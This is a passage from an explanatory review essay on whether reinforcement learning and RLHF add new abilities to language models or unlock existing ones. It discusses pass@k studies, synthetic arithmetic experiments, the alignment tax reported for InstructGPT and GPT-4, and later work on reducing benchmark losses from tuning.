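They also explain how rewarding correct answers can improve reasoning. Suppose correct reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time and flawed reasoning 10% of the time, and that 20% of the model's attempts use correct reasoning. The average reward is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. Attempts with correct reasoning average 0.64 above this, and flawed ones 0.16 below, so training makes correct reasoning more common. This holds whenever correct reasoning is more likely than flawed reasoning to produce the right answer. The explanation doesn't show that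 the reasoning is new, though, because the model has to produce some correct reasoning before training can reward it.

Yue and colleagues had anticipated the problem of guessing. They read the base model's solutions to the hardest problems it solved by hand, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 GSM8K problems and 5 of 6 AIME 2024 problems, though these samples are small. Wen and colleagues checked far more solutions using a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with manual checks on some of the hardest problems. That model may rate solutions more highly when they resemble those of models trained with reinforcement learning. Wen and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence that pass@k overstates the ability of base models, but not conclusive evidence that reinforcement learning adds abilities.

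### Experiments with a known starting point

Nobody outside Alibaba knows exactly what data Qwen was pretrained on, so it is hard to say what was new to it. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this uncertainty by pretraining their own small models on artificial arithmetic problems that took 2 to 10 operations. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning on problems of various lengths, and gave credit only when every step was right.

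Zhang and colleagues found that on problems of 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised the model's pass@1 but not its pass@128, so it only made the model more reliable. When they trained the model on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could occasionally solve, pass@128 rose both on those problems and on problems of 15 to 20 operations, where the base model had scored close to zero. The largest gain was 42 points. Zhang and colleagues think this explains why earlier studies disagreed. Yue and colleagues had tested models on standard mathematics and code, which pretraining covers heavily, while the studies that found new abilities had used unfamiliar tasks.

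Pretraining still mattered. Zhang and colleagues tried to use reinforcement learning to transfer the skill to problems with a different setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. This failed when the new setting made up 0.1% or less of the pretraining data, but worked when it made up 1%.

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, separated choosing a method from getting better at it. They taught a Qwen model to solve arithmetic puzzles by working forwards from the start, backwards from the result, or either way at random. Each method suited one of the two types of puzzle. After reinforcement learning on longer puzzles, the model that knew both methods had learned which to use and got at least 95% right. The models that knew one method levelled off at about 60% and 50%. They got better at their own method but never discovered the other, possibly in part because the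 training penalized moving too far from the starting model, which discourages finding new methods.

These two studies are fairly consistent. Reinforcement learning can extend a method to longer problems, but there is little sign that it produces one from nothing. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) also found that models learned to combine familiar steps in arrangements they had not seen in training.

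Combining familiar steps more reliably can greatly increase how often a model solves a problem. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the base model gets each right 10% of the time. It will get all ten right once in ten billion tries, on average. If training on shorter problems raises each step to 90%, the model will solve the whole problem about 35% of the time. The base model could already do every step, but sampling it k times would almost never have produced the full solution for any realistic k.

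### Does the size of the training still matter?

Fu's argument from the small size of tuning relied on both data and compute, but reinforcement learning can combine a lot of compute with very little data. A developer can use any amount of compute to generate answers, while the check on each answer provides at most one bit of information, right or wrong. In the main experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the checks on 200,000 samples provided at most 25 kilobytes, not counting the problems themselves. Reinforcement learning could therefore take up most of a training budget and still be tiny by Fu's measure of data.

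But reinforcement learning can add an ability even when it supplies little outside information. Game-playing programs have used it to discover strategies in Go and surpass human players, although their only feedback from each game is who won. Mao and colleagues make a related point about mathematics. A well-posed problem already determines its answer, so training can't add information about the answer in the technical sense, but it can add the ability to work the answer out.

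Their OLMo experiment also weakens the argument that so little training can't add abilities. The later version had trained on only 5 billion more tokens than the earlier one, about 0.13% of the earlier one's 3.9 trillion. Fu and colleagues had considered 0.4% of pretraining compute too little to give Flan-PaLM new abilities. Yet those 5 billion tokens raised the model's accuracy from 2.5% to 13.5% and made it much more responsive to further training.

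The evidence for unlocking also comes mostly from short training runs on models of up to 32 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues reproduced DAPO's training on 32 processors in a little over two weeks, which is very little compute by the standards of a leading lab. Shao and colleagues limited their conclusion to the amounts of compute used in open-source work. Yue and colleagues wrote only about current methods, and suggested that longer training, or training in which a model acts over many turns, might go further.

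*ProRL* (2025) tried longer training. According to Wen and colleagues, it found new reasoning patterns but also a drop in pass@k, and suggested that earlier experiments had covered only one subject and stopped before the models could explore much. They also cite *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025), which reported gains in pass@k at up to 1,024 tries and a lasting lead on recent programming problems, where guesses rarely pass the tests.

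Longer training also lets developers keep raising the difficulty. Zhang and colleagues recommend choosing problems that the model fails on one try but solves in several, and updating the selection as the model improves. After enough rounds, a model could solve problems that its base model would never have solved in any practical number of tries, even if each round only made it more reliable at problems it could already sometimes solve.

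## Do instruction tuning and RLHF cost a model its in-context learning?

Fu and colleagues blamed supervised tuning for the loss of in-context learning in text-davinci-002. They thought text-davinci-003, an RLHF model, had recovered some of it. They associated RLHF with a near-total loss only in ChatGPT, which they took to be a tradeoff for keeping track of a conversation.

"Losing in-context learning" can mean that a model scores lower than before when the prompt contains examples, or that it gains less from the examples than it used to. In OpenAI's results on RTE, a test of whether a statement follows from a passage, the second happened without the first. GPT-3 scored 56.3% zero-shot and 61.4% with examples, while a version trained with RLHF scored 70.4% and 71.1%. Examples added only 0.7 points to the tuned model's score, compared with 5.1 for GPT-3, but the tuned model still scored almost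 ten points higher than GPT-3 when both had examples.

Fu and colleagues had the impression that examples in the prompt influenced ChatGPT less. This could mean that it had become worse at learning from them, or just that it needed them less.

### What OpenAI meant by the tax

Ouyang and colleagues defined an alignment tax as an additional cost of aligning a model. In their case, it was lower scores on public language benchmarks, with or without examples in the prompt. They worried that a high tax would give developers a reason to use more capable but unaligned models. Fu and colleagues also used the term for lower benchmark scores, but extended it to supervised tuning and the loss of in-context learning.

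With examples in the prompt, RLHF lowered GPT-3's score for French-to-English translation from 39.9 to 26.6 on BLEU. On SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, the score fell from 69.8 to 52.0. These are big losses. OpenAI's remedy was to keep training the model on some ordinary pretraining text during the reinforcement learning, so that it maximized this quantity:

```
E[ r(x, y) − β · log( π_RL(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x) ) ]  +  γ · E[ log π_RL(z) ]
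```

Here x is a customer's prompt, y is the answer that the model writes, z is a piece of pretraining text, and E means an average. The terms work as follows:

- r(x, y) is the reward model's score for the answer.
- π_RL(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to the answer, and π_SFT(y|x) is the probability that the supervised model gives to it. The logarithm of their ratio is a penalty for drifting away from the supervised model, and β sets its strength. At OpenAI's default of 0.02, making an answer ten times as likely as before costs about 0.05 points of reward.
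- log π_RL(z) is higher when the model predicts pretraining text well, and γ sets how much this counts. With γ at zero, the formula describes plain RLHF. OpenAI settled on 27.8 for all its model sizes.

Ouyang and colleagues tested whether the drift penalty could protect the model's old abilities without any pretraining text, using their smallest model, with 1.3 billion parameters. Even with β at 100 times its default, the model did not fully recover on SQuAD or on DROP, a reading test that involves some arithmetic, and its reward fell sharply. Setting γ to 20 or more reversed the losses. The penalty probably fell short because it applies only to answers to customers' prompts, few of which exercise the skills that the benchmarks test.

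Adding the pretraining text to training barely changed how much labelers liked the answers. They preferred the resulting 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3 had a carefully chosen few-shot prompt. But the large model still trailed GPT-3 in translation and on DROP, and when OpenAI trained the smallest model for twice as long, its scores on SQuAD and DROP fell slightly below GPT-3's again.

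### GPT-3 with and without examples

Fu and colleagues supported their claim about benchmarks by noting that many papers had found code-davinci-002 to be the best performer. That shows tuning lowered some scores, but not that in-context learning in particular was what suffered. The InstructGPT paper has better data for this, because OpenAI tested GPT-3 and three tuned versions of it on the same tasks, both zero-shot and with examples. The table averages the scores of the 175-billion-parameter models on eight of those tasks. (The average is crude, since it mixes accuracy with measures of word overlap.)

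| Model | Zero-shot | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 58.9 | 63.1 |
| Supervised tuning | 55.5 | 62.6 |
| RLHF | 52.6 | 56.1 |
| RLHF with pretraining text | 57.7 | 64.8 |

Supervised tuning lowered the zero-shot score by 3.4 points and left the score with examples almost unchanged. Fu's account of text-davinci-002, if it applied here, would predict a higher zero-shot score and a lower score with examples. Plain RLHF lowered the score by 7 points even with examples, and adding pretraining text more than reversed that drop.

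So the results support Fu's guess that pretraining text, rather than RLHF, explains the recovery in text-davinci-003. They don't support the idea that supervised tuning caused the earlier loss. Text-davinci-002 may still have lost some in-context learning ability that this supervised model did not, because it started from a different base model and learned from highly rated model outputs as well. OpenAI's labelers had also written some prompts with several worked examples, and training on these may have helped preserve the supervised model's in-context learning.

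Supervised tuning cut the zero-shot score on DROP from 27.5 to 15.8, probably because the tuned model answered in the wrong form rather than because it had forgotten how to read a passage. With four examples in the prompt, it scored 35.9 and GPT-3 scored 35.3, and four examples are unlikely to have retaught it a skill it had lost.

DROP's scoring makes this likely because it measures how many words an answer shares with the expected one. If the expected answer is "25 to 44" and the model writes "People aged 25 to 44", the answer contains all three expected words, but the two extra words lower the score from 1 to 0.75. A wordier model loses points this way on every question. Examples show the model how short its answers should be.

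Wordiness explains the losses from plain RLHF less convincingly. Even with examples, the plain RLHF model scored only 27.8 on DROP, and its translation score rose by 2.4 points, leaving it 13 points behind GPT-3. Either it had lost some ability or its new style was too strong for a few examples to overcome.

### Declining to answer

A refusal normally counts as a wrong answer, so a model can also lose points by becoming more cautious. Fu and colleagues saw one kind of caution as RLHF's most impressive effect, because they thought the training had taught models to recognize questions beyond their knowledge.

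Ouyang and colleagues ran a relevant test using TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. They asked the questions after six sample questions and answers, then again with an added instruction to beware of common myths and reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. The table shows how the instruction changed the 175-billion-parameter models' answers, as graded by models trained for the purpose. The remaining answers were true but uninformative, like "I have no comment".

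| Model | True and informative | False |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 25.1% → 24.2% | 71.6% → 56.2% |
| Supervised tuning | 27.1% → 20.6% | 48.5% → 14.8% |
| RLHF | 75.2% → 58.8% | 24.5% → 5.6% |
| RLHF with pretraining text | 68.9% → 31.5% | 28.8% → 39.0% |

The plain RLHF model lost 22% of its informative true answers and 77% of its false ones. A model that declined to answer at random would lose the same share of each, so the RLHF model distinguished, to some extent, reliable answers from unreliable ones. Fu and colleagues would expect this. But the supervised model was nearly as selective, losing 24% and 69%. Even GPT-3, which had no tuning, lost about a fifth of its false answers and hardly any true ones.

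The ability therefore seems to have existed before RLHF. This fits the essay's general view, that tuning unlocks existing abilities, better than it fits the special credit the essay gave to RLHF. Some false answers may also have disappeared because the instruction mentioned myths. The ability was also fragile. Training with pretraining text protected benchmark scores best, but the resulting model did worst here. The instruction more than halved its informative true answers and raised its share of false ones.

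### Did the tax disappear in larger models?

OpenAI reported almost no alignment tax for GPT-4. On the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams, the base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%. Schmidt (2023) quotes these figures from OpenAI's GPT-4 paper in a university lecture, *Chain of thought prompting, Instruction tuning*. OpenAI concluded that the model's ability to pass exams came mainly from pretraining.

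That result supports Fu's unlocking claim and counts against a general alignment tax. But an average can hide gains on some exams and losses on others, and a change of style can do little to lower scores on multiple-choice questions. OpenAI said the two models were hard to compare fairly on free-response questions because its way of collecting answers probably favoured a model that follows instructions.

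A much smaller model clearly lost some of its abilities during RLHF. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2024) tuned OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, on conversations. They then applied a simple form of RLHF, in which the model writes several answers to each prompt and trains on the one that the reward model scores highest. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension kept getting worse. Common-sense question answering improved at first and then declined too, so how much a model loses depends on when the developers stop training.

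The remedy that worked best was surprisingly simple. Lin and colleagues took a weighted average of the model's parameters from before and after RLHF:

```
averaged model = (1 − α) · before + α · after
```

Moving α from 0 to 1 trades old abilities for reward, but for a given reward, averaging lost less of those abilities than almost any other method they tried. They also tested OpenAI's approach of mixing in pretraining text. Even with four times as much pretraining text as RLHF data, it did worse than averaging on two of three benchmarks. They suspect that the sample, about 0.01% of the pretraining data, was too small to represent everything the model had learned.

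OpenAI may have used countermeasures on GPT-4 that Lin and colleagues did not use on their small model, so comparing the two doesn't establish that the tax goes away with size. By May 2023, Fu did not regard the tax as a reason to avoid RLHF. In *Chain-of-Thought Hub*, Fu and colleagues advised open-source developers to build better base models and explore RLHF.

### Losses without alignment

Tuning a model for one skill can also weaken its other abilities. A month after the essay, Fu and colleagues deliberately accepted this loss in *Specializing Smaller Language Models towards Multi-Step Reasoning*. They tuned small Flan-T5 models on data they had generated with code-davinci-002, which improved the models' multi-step mathematics but lowered their scores on BIG-Bench Hard, a broad collection of difficult tasks.

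A model can even lose much of its ability to follow instructions, which instruction tuning is supposed to provide. In *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on long mathematical solutions. Its average on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 20.1% to 36.8%, but its score on IFEval, a test of following checkable instructions, fell from 78.1% to 33.5%. The same tuning lowered a Qwen model's IFEval score from 73.9% to 54.4%.

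Llama's score on MMLU-Pro, a hard test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects, rose from 43.7% to 50.3%, so the damage was far from general. Some of the IFEval loss may come from style, since a model trained to reason at length could easily break a word limit or run past the 4,096 tokens that Zhu and colleagues allowed for each answer.

They avoided most of the loss by borrowing the clipping rule from reinforcement learning. Ordinary supervised tuning keeps raising the probability of each token in the training answers. Their version stops once a token is 28% more likely than it was in a recent copy of the model. With this method, Llama kept an IFEval score of 69.8% and reached 35.9% in mathematics. Starting with a phase of ordinary tuning raised the mathematics score to 38.4% but lowered IFEval to 33.1%. Later reinforcement learning on mathematics did not restore the ordinarily tuned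 model's IFEval score, which ended at 31.9%.

### Which data and which tasks

Two studies from 2026 look more closely at where the losses come from. Both used direct preference optimization (DPO), a common substitute for RLHF that needs no reward model. DPO trains the model on pairs of answers, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Both studies started from models that had already had supervised tuning, and neither measured how much the models gained from examples in the prompt, so they are evidence about OpenAI's alignment tax more than about in-context learning.

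In *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026) tested which preference pairs most harm a model's general performance. They sorted a dataset into fifths by how strongly Llama 3.1 8B Instruct already favoured one answer in each pair, and trained a separate model on each fifth. Training on the fifth where the model's preferences were weakest lowered its average score on five general benchmarks by 0.08 points. Training on the fifth where they were strongest lowered it by 3.48 points, and the model also learned less about people's preferences. Training adds little when the model already strongly favours the answer people prefer, and reversing a strong preference for the other answer requires a large change to the weights.

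Kim and colleagues combined this measure with two others, one to avoid pairs whose answers differed greatly in length and one to avoid pairs whose vocabulary resembled that of the general benchmarks. They kept the best 5% of the data. The table shows the results for harmlessness training. "Preference gain" is the increase in how often the model gives the preferred answer a higher probability than the other answer in new pairs.

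| Training data | Llama: benchmark loss | Llama: preference gain | Qwen2.5 7B: benchmark loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5.42 | 8.67 | 1.49 |
| Random 5% | 1.08 | 7.00 | 0.70 |
| Selected 5% | 0.93 | 10.82 | 0.13 |

For Llama, nearly all the reduction in the alignment tax came from using less data, and a random 5% of the data reduced it almost as much as a carefully chosen 5%. Careful selection had more effect on what the model learned than on the tax. For Qwen, careful selection noticeably reduced the loss, although the loss was small to begin with. Harmlessness training can also make a model refuse more often, and a benchmark average doesn't show how many of the lost points are refusals.

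In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) separated errors of form from errors of content. Yuan tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on preference pairs about company filings, and repeated the training eight times. Most of the pairs favoured long analytical answers. Yuan then tested the model on three tasks with strict formats.

| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting three facts from a passage | 97.5% | 97.0% |
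| Writing a software command in JSON, a structured data format | 98.8% | 95.2% |
| Sorting a request under one of five labels | 93.8% | 63.6% |

Performance fell most on the sorting task, perhaps because a bare label is very different from a long analytical answer. By the end, 10.6% of the outputs were not valid labels. Some were made up in the right style, such as "TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2". Another 25.8% were valid labels but wrong, so about two thirds of the loss came from choosing the wrong label rather than producing an invalid one.

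The extraction task showed the opposite. Partway through training, the model's accuracy appeared to collapse to 61.6% under strict scoring. Most of the errors were trivial, such as writing "Item 1" where the answer key had "1". When Yuan accepted either form, accuracy was 98.8%.

A model's token probabilities can also change substantially with little effect on its accuracy. In the JSON task, the probability of each token in the correct answer fell on average to about 35% of its earlier value, not much better than the 23% in the sorting task. But the correct tokens usually remained the most likely ones, so the model still wrote the right command and lost only 3.5 points of accuracy. Yuan tested one small model on three tasks, and the results may not carry over to larger models.
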